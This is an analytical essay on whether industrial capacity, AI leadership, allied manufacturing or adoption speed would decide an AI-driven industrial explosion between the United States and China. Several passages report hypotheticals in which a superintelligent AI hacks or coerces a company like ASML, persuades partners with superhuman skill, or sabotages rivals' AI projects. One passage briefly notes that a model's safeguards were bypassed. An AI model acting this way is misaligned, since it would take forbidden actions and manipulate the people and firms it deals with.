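If automated industry doubled every year, America would need a head start of about eight months to match China's value added, which is 1.6 times its own. To match China's gross output, which is three times as large, it would need about 19 months. Alexander estimates that America leads in AI models by one to two years, which is in the same range. So if that whole lead turned into a head start in automated production, China's larger industry might not be enough to keep it ahead.

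It probably wouldn't all turn into a head start, since America would spend part of the time building robots and finding parts. For the premise to fail in a way that mattered, at least one of these would have to be true:

- American labs keep their best models secret and secure, and rivals take years to rediscover the methods.
- AI progress speeds up so much that a lead of a few months separates a useful assistant from something far more capable than any human. Alexander accepts that China's advantage in robots and drones would then count for much less.
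- Rivals can copy the models but can't get enough chips to run them in large numbers.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, leans towards the view that humanoid robots are not yet useful because they have bad "brains" rather than bad bodies. If so, whoever solves that problem could suddenly make existing robots much more valuable. The country with the most robots and robot factories would benefit most if the solution spread within months, but if it stayed secret, the inventor would have time to build its own.

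### The next five years and a fully automated economy

Most of these claims are about the next several years. Schmidt and Xu say that China is already "pulling ahead" in physical AI, but also think that American software could still win and that many humanoids can't do skilled work reliably. Zhang writes about the next phase of AI in cars, drones and robots, and concedes that China trails in the most advanced models. In a later essay, Yang and Zhang (2026) say that America could build the best models and still lose the AI-led industrial revolution, but only if the value comes from cheap, widespread use rather than from the models.

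Wang expects Chinese firms to take over more advanced industries in the next decade, with chips and aviation as the main gaps. He points out that a manufacturing power can use AI to produce more drones and munitions, while Americans may use it for "more powerpoints and lawsuits". He is also wary of people who expect automation to save American manufacturing, because Chinese factories tend to be ahead in automation too. But he doesn't think any country will get a decisive advantage from AI, and he doesn't expect China to succeed more broadly.

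SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim in this group, and the only one plainly about an industrial explosion. It says that China is the only country positioned for full automation, and that robots building robots would keep lowering costs and raising quality until other countries could hardly compete. As an early sign, it cites a factory in Guangdong where robots already build a new robot every half hour. A director there thinks the rate could reach one a minute, and SemiAnalysis agrees. At that rate, the factory would make about 525,000 robots a year, nearly as many as the whole world installed in 2023, but a single plant would probably run out of gearboxes and customers long before reaching that output. The SemiAnalysis report also relies on the robot density figure that the International Federation of Robotics has since corrected.

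Some of the evidence for the near term wouldn't apply to a fully automated economy. Skilled workers would no longer be an advantage if robots could do their jobs, nor would a large domestic market if most of the output went into building more factories. Machine tools, parts suppliers and power plants would still matter, because the first generations of robots would need them.

The industrial-base view is more convincing if full automation arrives in the late 2030s than if it arrives before 2030, even though the evidence for it describes China's industry today. Patel expects China to catch up dramatically in chips if AI takes longer to transform the economy. Alexander thinks China can't seriously compete in computing power until about 2035, but will then most likely have a large advantage because of its factories and energy supply.

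## The case that the leader in AI would win

The argument that the largest industrial base would win depends on rivals being able to copy the best AI quickly. If they can't, today's factories may matter much less. An AI system that could design cheaper robots, and factories that build them faster, would shorten the time industry takes to double, and after several doublings the original machines would be a small fraction of the total. It might also design weapons good enough to defeat a much larger arsenal before the factories had multiplied at all.

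### Aschenbrenner's early statement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He imagines billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be just as decisive. If AI progress suddenly sped up, a lead of a few months might be enough.

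The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can beat more weapons. It is weaker evidence that better technology can make up for having fewer factories, because the coalition also had far more factories than Iraq and had spent years producing its better weapons in quantity. A country with superintelligence would get the designs for better weapons first but would still have to build the weapons.

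Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make up for the leader's shortage of manufacturing capacity. He thinks automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year and let the leader build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Growth at that rate wouldn't close a large industrial gap by itself. At 30% a year, a two-year head start would multiply output by about 1.7, which would do little more than cancel China's current lead in manufacturing value added. His argument therefore depends mostly on how much better the leader's weapons and machines would be than its rival's.

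Davidson also thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines and sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles. His case needs some way to overcome deterrence, because a country with nuclear weapons can resist a much richer one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out to him that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson replied that a big enough economic lead would probably produce the technology to disarm nuclear-armed rivals eventually, but he called this speculative.

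Aschenbrenner thinks industrial capacity still matters. He expects the largest AI training projects to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and thinks supplying that power will be harder than getting the chips. China has added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He therefore thinks China could compete by building more than America and stealing its algorithms, unless American labs greatly improve their security.

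### Kokotajlo and Davidson on head starts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. In his online exchange with Davidson, he said a lead of years in AI would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be.

In his example, Israel reaches superintelligence six months before the United States. It would convert its factories to make cheap, effective robots, sell software, drugs and films abroad, and spend the income on minerals. By the time American factories were making their first robots, Israel's would be making advanced robots and weapons in large numbers.

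Kokotajlo concedes that the example is unlikely because the United States has so much more computing power that it would probably catch up sooner. This is a big concession because most small countries are short of chips as well as factories.

The claim depends on secrets being much easier to keep than they are now. Once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know anything worth stealing, and foreign governments couldn't place spies among the researchers. The leader's AI would also be better at stopping hackers.

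Rivals could still buy the leader's products and take them apart, but their human engineers would need about as long to do this as they do today. If the leader's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, it would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months, so anything a rival copied would be obsolete before it reached production.

Davidson replied that spies and hackers probably account for only a small part of how technology spreads. Companies reveal more by selling products and publishing results. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, it included a chart of how the model's performance improved with more computing. That chart made similar systems much easier to build.

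Davidson also asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, even though copiers start with more clues. He was imagining rivals with good AI, while Kokotajlo was imagining them with none, or with AI that was months behind. Davidson then accepted that months could matter a great deal. In the fastest scenarios, he estimated, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. A German firm using Chinese AI might well copy too slowly to keep up.

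Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what happens next. Davidson thinks software progress must eventually slow down, and that rivals would then get AI about as good as the leader's. To stay ahead, the leader would need most of the world's productive machinery by that point. That would require its machines to double every three months or less, and he doubts they could do so that soon. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would be building machinery while its software was still improving. He calls his picture of the industrial explosion an extremely unconfident best guess.

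Davidson also objects that the leader would need help from existing companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could refuse a poor offer and wait six months to deal with whoever was in second place. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, or lure away its staff and suppliers. Davidson replies that ASML keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in people's heads, so replacing it would take many months even with much better AI. Those months would use up much of a six-month lead.

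Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader could sabotage its rivals' AI projects and so keep its monopoly for years. This would give the leader the time it needs, but it would make the condition that nobody attacks the leader harder to meet, because a rival that discovered the sabotage would have a strong reason to attack while it still could.

### What Anthropic and the White House assume about factories

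Two policy papers from 2026 also argue that leading in AI is important, but neither discusses manufacturing much. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying its models, and by 2028 its AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and China is only a few months behind.

Anthropic divides the competition into the quality of AI models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability, and ranks model quality first. It discusses factories mainly as chip plants, where China is weak. The company expects a new AI capability in targeting or coordinating drone swarms to reach the battlefield within weeks. That is plausible for software that runs on existing drones, but a country short of drones would have to build them first.

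Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster, which is close to what supporters of the industrial-base view expect. The company would profit from much of what it recommends, including action against rivals that copy its models, though this doesn't make its analysis wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is named after the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. It examines whether AI could cause a second divergence, and ranks countries by investment, performance and adoption. The United States comes first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese state was expected to spend about $56 billion in 2025.

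None of these rankings measures manufacturing, although the paper is named after the Industrial Revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers explains that rich countries already have plenty of machines and grow mainly by using them more efficiently. That is true today, but it wouldn't be in an industrial explosion. The council mentions this possibility, citing an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy could grow by 45% a year if AI could do every human job, but it excludes human-level AI from most of its analysis. The paper therefore supports the claim that America leads in AI today, but not that this lead would decide who leads an industrial explosion.

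### How long the AI lead is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best publicly available American ones. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

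In July 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to have almost vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did much worse than they did at exploiting software flaws in later tests by CAISI, a US government body. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

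In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, which is the newest estimate and one of the longest. He blames export controls, China's still-maturing chip systems and a crackdown on copying. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a record-low performance gap of about 3%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few percentage points on a test can represent many months of work.

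The estimates differ partly because people measure the gap in different ways. The British testers placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between an American model from August 2025 and one from November 2025, so the choice of comparison alone changes the answer by three months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models, but admits this can hide a sudden jump like Kimi K3.

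The longer estimates are probably more relevant to an industrial explosion. Clark reports that the gap grows somewhat on long hacking exercises with many steps, and designing a robot factory is also long and complex in this way.

The figures also leave out models that labs keep to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If American labs typically used their best models for three months before releasing anything as good, an eight-month public gap would mean an actual gap of 11 months. However, Anthropic says that Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models private, so comparisons based on open models may make China look further behind than it is. A total lead of six to 12 months seems a reasonable guess, compared with Scott Alexander's one to two years.

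### Why the gap could widen or stay small

A lead in AI can become more important without getting longer. If AI made AI research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The lead might also get longer, because the country with more computing power could run more AI researchers and more experiments. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power produces better algorithms, and then a lasting lead in AI.

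A recent technical change may strengthen this effect. James Tillman, writing for Forethought, argues that some models' results now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. If so, a lab could devote enormous computing power to one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. A rival with an equally good model but fewer chips couldn't do the same.

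Chinese labs, however, have several ways to keep up. One is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Open-weight models also let each lab build on the others' work. They would also give factories in many countries access to fairly good AI, which makes Davidson's picture of capable rivals more realistic than Kokotajlo's picture of rivals without it.

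Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion might stop selling access and use all its computing for research. The lost revenue would make it harder to pay for robots and factories. An American company that wanted to use foreign factories would also have to let its AI direct work there, where other people could watch. Secrecy therefore helps a country keep its AI lead but makes it harder to use that lead to build machines quickly, unless the country has enough factories of its own.

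### A lead in space

The United States' lead in space launch might also make up for its weaker manufacturing. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket flies regularly. They consider whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space, and whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

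Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than industry on Earth. The first country there could take the best orbits and gain experience sooner. Once it could build machines from material already in space, it would no longer have to launch everything from Earth. Interceptors in orbit that shoot down missiles might also give it a military advantage.

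This route depends less on AI than on rockets, which are manufactured goods. A country with a much larger industry could build more of them once it had a good reusable design. It could also jam or hack a rival's satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack launch sites. The first space factories would need robots and equipment from Earth, so a lead in launch would most help a country that could already make plenty of both or buy them from allies.

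## The case that an alliance's combined industry would decide

The United States has the best AI but much less industry than China. US allies have enough factories to make up the difference, so a coalition could have both the better AI and the larger industrial base. Combined manufacturing totals support this view, but they matter little unless the members act together quickly.

### Campbell and Doshi on allied scale

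Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, made the best-known version of this case in *Underestimating China* (2025). They distinguish a country's size from its scale, meaning its ability to turn size into efficiency. Britain industrialised first, but Germany and the United States copied its methods and applied them to larger populations and home markets. Between 1870 and 1910, Britain's steel production doubled to 6.5 million tons, US production grew sixfold to 23 million, and Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half.

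Campbell and Doshi fear that the United States is now in Britain's position. Their remedy is "allied scale", in which allies pool their markets, technology and production. Japan and South Korea would help build American ships, Taiwan would build chip plants in the United States, and America would share its best military technology. All would put up a common tariff wall against China. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi also proposes an economic version of NATO's mutual defence clause, under which members would respond together if China put economic pressure on one of them.

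The British example also shows how this could fail. Some British thinkers wanted to bind Canada, Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa into a "Greater Britain", but the effort came late and the colonies developed separately. America's allies are independent states that compete with it and one another in cars, steel and chips. Doshi conceded in a talk that the coalition's advantage is so far "entirely theoretical", according to *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026) from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

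### Adding up allied industry

Doshi says the coalition has about half of the world's manufacturing and China a third. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he put the coalition's share at 1.5 to 2 times China's. The 2024 figures for value added from Cargoson roughly support him:

| Members, adding one group at a time | Combined value added | Multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.9 trillion | 0.6 |
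| plus the European Union | $5.6 trillion | 1.2 |
| plus Japan and South Korea | $6.9 trillion | 1.5 |
| plus India and Mexico | $7.8 trillion | 1.7 |
| plus Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Australia | about $8.6 trillion | about 1.8 |

The last row includes a rough estimate of $800 billion for Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Australia combined. The coalition depends heavily on Europe, because the United States, Japan and South Korea together produce about 10% less than China.

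These totals use market exchange rates, which overstate the coalition's size relative to China's. If China's value added is two to three times America's, as a comparison of steel and car prices suggests, it would be worth $5.8 trillion to $8.7 trillion in American prices. The top of that range is as large as the coalition's total. But the coalition's total would also rise in American prices, because many goods are cheaper in India, Mexico and East Asia than in the United States.

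The coalition's lead is probably smaller on gross output, because in 2020 China produced more on that measure than the next nine countries combined, most of which are coalition members.

If output doubled every year in an industrial explosion, China could make up even a lead of 1.5 to 1.8 times with seven to ten months of extra growth. A coalition that spent a year negotiating over who would build what, while China was already growing, would lose its size advantage before it started building.

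### Rhodium's eight layers

An alliance can also have a large combined output and still lack a part of the supply chain it needs. Goujon and colleagues, analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group, therefore compare China with a "G7+" coalition in eight layers of the technology that AI depends on. The coalition consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel, and excludes India.

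Each side gets a score from 0 to 4, based mainly on its share of world supply. A side with half the supply scores 2, and one with all of it scores 4. In a few cases the score also reflects the size of the side's home market or its technical ability. Each category's score is the average of its products' scores, and the layer's score is the average of its categories' scores.

In chipmaking equipment, for example, the coalition makes all the lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and scores 4.0 for them. It makes 72% of one type of cleaning machine and scores 2.9 for that. Its average across ten kinds of equipment is 3.5. Averaging this with its scores for materials and three kinds of chip production gives a semiconductor score of 3.2.

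The table shows the coalition's score followed by China's, now and in two scenarios for 2035.

| Layer | Now | "Winning" | "Game Over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud computing | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
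| Communications networks | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Applications and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |

Semiconductors provide the best evidence here that the United States needs allies. Its partners account for 2.5 of the coalition's 3.2 points, while the United States accounts for only 0.7, barely more than China's 0.6.

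The score for AI models combines test results with downloads of open-weight models, where China leads, so the tie doesn't mean that the models are equally good. Simple averages also hide chokepoints, because a country without lithography machines can't make advanced chips, however many cleaning machines it has.

The areas where China leads are worrying for an industrial explosion. Of the three most physical layers (raw materials, energy and devices), China stays ahead in raw materials and devices even in "Winning". The main exception is industrial robots, a category within devices, where the coalition scores 2.5 and China 1.3. The eight layers don't include machine tools, which a hardware loop would also need.

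In "Winning", the allies keep Chinese equipment out of their networks because they fear cyberattacks. This gives their own firms a protected market large enough to justify new factories. The allies also lower trade barriers among themselves, raise tariffs on China together, and agree on further tariffs that take effect automatically if China cuts off vital materials. China is left with more factory capacity than its home market can use.

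In "Game Over", the United States bullies its partners and assumes they will accept dependence on its technology. Each partner tries to build its own chips, data centres and networks at too small a scale to be efficient, and many quietly accept Chinese money and parts to do so. The United States relaxes its export controls in return for minerals and trade deals, and eventually leaves Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely to defend themselves.

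Goujon and colleagues present these scenarios as choices rather than forecasts. "Game Over" assumes that no sudden breakthrough turns a lead in AI into lasting dominance. The scenarios are therefore useful for judging how large an industrial base each side might have when an industrial explosion began, but not who would win one.

### Whether an AI leader could use foreign factories

Allied factories would help the United States only if its AI could direct them. Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks American AI companies would be eager to supply that AI. They would have abundant AI for planning and design, but it is worth much less without workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are abroad. The companies would therefore compete fiercely to supply foreign manufacturers. If the US government stopped them, they would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese AI companies might take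 the business. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to happen abroad, as in his example of German factories directed by American AI.

Adding its partners' factories would almost triple the industry that the United States could direct with its AI, from $2.9 trillion of value added to $8.6 trillion. If output doubled every year, the United States would need about 19 months to grow that much alone, which is longer than its probable lead in AI of six to 12 months. The estimate assumes that every partner takes part from the beginning and that American AI works as well in foreign factories as at home.

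The split of profits between the two sides would depend on competition among AI companies. Suppose AI raised a German factory's value added from €100 million a year to €300 million. If only one American company had AI this good, it could charge nearly €200 million a year for it. If several did, they would undercut one another, and Davidson thinks the German firm might keep most of the gain.

If chips were scarce, AI companies could charge a lot even while competing, because they couldn't serve every factory. But if a free Chinese model could raise the factory's value added to €250 million, its owner wouldn't pay more than about €50 million extra for the American one.

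Whoever took the profits, the machines would be in Germany and under its government's control. As they multiplied there, Germany's share of the coalition's industry might grow while America's shrank. American companies could try to prevent this by buying the factories or shipping the first robots home, but then Germany would have less reason to cooperate.

Members might also worry that, after the alliance won, some of them would exclude the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world's output. A group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. This risk might deter countries from joining, although Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the alliance together. His argument also requires the alliance to start with more than half of world output, which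 he says America and its allies already have.

### If a partner refuses

A partner's bargaining power depends on how hard it is to replace. If a German car-parts maker refused to work with American AI, a Japanese or Korean one might agree. ASML is much harder to replace, and so is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

In his online exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson argued that the leader in AI would do better to work with ASML and TSMC than to try to leapfrog them. It could sell them access to its AI or buy them. If it tried to replace them, the country in second place could team up with them and narrow the gap. ASML also built its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so hiring those suppliers wouldn't produce a copy quickly. Davidson wasn't sure whether ASML or the AI company would keep the profits from better machines, but he agreed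 that an AI with superhuman persuasion, or military pressure from the leader's government, could win the leader better terms.

Refusing would also hurt the partner, which would lose sales and perhaps its own access to the best AI. A threat to delay is more believable than a threat never to cooperate, and delay might be enough. If output doubled every year, a dispute over chip machines that stopped the leader's growth for six months would leave its output about 30% lower than it would otherwise have been.

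Davidson also considers a complete break in trade. In his example, output in every country falls by two thirds. At one doubling a year, recovery would take about 19 months, and at one a week, less than two weeks. He concludes that a country might accept the loss in return for lasting dominance. This assumes that growth can resume without the missing partner. If the leader needed a year to learn how to make ASML's machines, it would lose more ground the faster others grew, because a rival that still had the machines could double its output many times in that year.

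The partners' bargaining power would probably fade. Once robots could build complete factories, the United States could add factories at home and would need fewer German or Japanese ones. Partners would therefore do best to bargain early, for example by demanding a share of the AI company or the right to run its models on their own computers.

### What could keep the coalition apart

Tariffs are the most immediate obstacle. A witness from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, told a US congressional subcommittee that America's 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium and a newer 10% tariff on many other imports apply to friends and rivals alike. These tariffs make American factories more expensive to build and equip. Campbell and Doshi warned in *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) that such tariffs could push partners towards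 China. Soon after the United States imposed high tariffs on India, its prime minister visited China for the first time in seven years.

Doshi replies that the alliances survived the Vietnam War, the end of the dollar's link to gold and the invasion of Iraq. In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance himself called for a trading bloc of allies at a meeting on minerals. But Doshi says that rebuilding trust will take time and should start with small projects. That may be good advice for a competition lasting decades, but an industrial explosion could be over before the small projects led to large ones.

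Allied factories also rely on Chinese parts. Goujon and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing all the Chinese components in Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. A coalition that shut out Chinese parts would get about a third as many robots for its money. The allies' combined value added doesn't show this dependence. It correctly excludes the price of imported parts, but a factory that can't get a $5 part may be unable to finish a $50,000 machine.

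A war could remove some of the coalition's most important members. South Korea and Taiwan probably account for less than a tenth of its value added, but they make most of its advanced chips. Two South Korean companies supply about 85% of the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC has more than 11 times the advanced production capacity of its main Chinese rivals. Even with TSMC's new plants in Arizona, a blockade of Taiwan would leave the coalition short of chips to run its AI. Goujon and colleagues think serious Chinese pressure on Taiwan, short of open war, is more likely during Donald Trump's presidency.

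Partners also fear losing access to American AI. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 model for every user days after launch. Someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, which led to an export-control shutdown. Goujon and colleagues report that the shutdown strengthened calls for countries to control their own AI. A similar shutdown could stop production at a factory that relied on an American model to direct its workers and robots.

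Such a factory might prefer a slightly worse open-weight model, since nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The United States could reassure its partners by letting them run its best models on their own computers, but that would make the models easier to steal. Without a guarantee of this kind, the partners might use American AI for design and Chinese AI to run their factories, which would weaken the coalition where cooperation matters most.

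## The case that adoption and institutions would decide

Good AI and plentiful factories do little for a country until its firms use the AI in the factories. Suppose American AI tripled the output of any factory that used it, while Chinese AI only doubled it. If 20% of American factories and 70% of Chinese ones used AI, American output would rise by 40% and Chinese output by 70%. On this view, the country that spread AI through its economy fastest would lead an industrial explosion, and its speed would depend largely on its schools, laws and government.

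### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the best-known version of this view in his Oxford thesis and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other firms and countries, affects the balance of power more than the monopoly profits a country collects by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Those profits are the usual explanation of how technology shifts power, according to Ding (2021). General-purpose technologies such as steam engines and electricity are useful in almost every industry, but they take decades to spread. In his account, the country with enough ordinary engineers and technicians to adapt these technologies to each workplace gains the most.

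Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, yet the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

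The third case is Japan. In the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. Japan never did, and Ding's explanation, which *Book Review* (2025) summarises, is that the United States used computers across many more industries. Japan's position then was a little like China's now, because it was very strong in hardware but had a rival that was better at software. One difference is that robots might be able to build more factories, which televisions and memory chips couldn't do.

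Three cases can't establish a general rule, and other things might explain each of them. The United States had more land and people than Britain or Germany, and Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Ding's claim is fairly narrow. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he was asking how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology was the main cause, and wasn't trying to explain the whole of it.

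Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, titled his review of the book "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (in the review collection *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Leaving out politics seems a serious omission when the technology is AI, because a government can block a technology that threatens its supporters or make firms buy one they don't want.

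Ding thinks people overrate China because they look at its inventions and its best companies. In his view, China is worse at spreading new technology than at developing it, and fewer of its universities train good AI engineers. Chinese sources reported low digitalisation at most of the country's manufacturers in 2022, which is consistent with his view. His theory therefore favours the United States, although American industry is smaller.

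However, AI might spread differently from earlier technologies, because an AI system can explain its own use to a factory manager and write the software that connects it to the machines. If AI did much of the engineers' work, a shortage of engineers would matter less, and China would lose one of its main disadvantages in Ding's account. AI might also spread in years instead of decades.

### Why organisations might still be slow

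Even AI that could do an engineer's job might have to wait for people to approve its plans and reorganise their work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the models' abilities will.

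They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Similar delays affect factories. Suppose a new plant takes six months to design and two years to get permits, build and test. An AI system that designed it in a day would cut the total from 30 months to about 24. Halving the time for permits, construction and testing would save 12 months, twice as much.

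Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as changeable. They ask whether drug testing could go faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and which rules prevent that. By the same reasoning, a country could gain a lot by finding safe ways to approve factories and power plants sooner.

They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Reorganising a factory is also open-ended, although output and defect rates give quicker feedback than writing a research paper does.

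Some caution about adopting AI is sensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A factory that trusted an equally unreliable system with heavy machinery could injure people or ruin its equipment.

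These delays are probably longest in existing workplaces, where managers and workers have to change their habits. That makes adoption especially important while AI is directing human labour. Once robots were building new factories, factory owners could design each one around AI from the start. They would still need land, electricity and permission to build, so a slow government could hold them back.

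### China's targets and American surveys

China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets of 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, instead describes these percentages as shares of key industrial sectors and attributes them to the 14th Five-Year Plan. Froman adds that the United States has no comparable plan.

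The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the centre of China's industrial system, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan also says China should "explore pathways" to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. But Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the government cares more about using AI to solve practical problems, such as a shrinking workforce. Many Chinese scientists see no conflict between the two aims, because they believe AI must act in the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. Qian suspects that a shortage of chips makes this theory attractive to them.

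Under a programme that began in June 2026, the Chinese government wants to identify more than 100 valuable uses for robots by the end of the year and be able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots by then, Cheung reports in *The Deployment Gap*. State-owned firms are to provide workplaces and be early customers. The programme is a way to learn what robots can do. It is far too small to replace the workforce, since even 50,000 robots would be only one for every 2,100 manufacturing employees in China.

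The main source for the United States is a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives the survey's latest results, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks down slightly older results by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

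| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | latest, reported December 2026 | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees | to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| The same, for all firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US businesses that paid for AI | September 2026 | over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
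| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The share of businesses that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about "any of its business functions", the figure rose to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". It includes a note that the term used to be AI, but some businesses may still answer differently.

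These figures can't show whether China is ahead. China's percentages are targets, while the American ones are based on what businesses say they did. The Chinese targets cover devices and agents, and the Census Bureau counts businesses. It counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as one where AI runs the production line. Chinese officials whose careers depend on meeting a target also have a reason to be lenient about what they count toward it.

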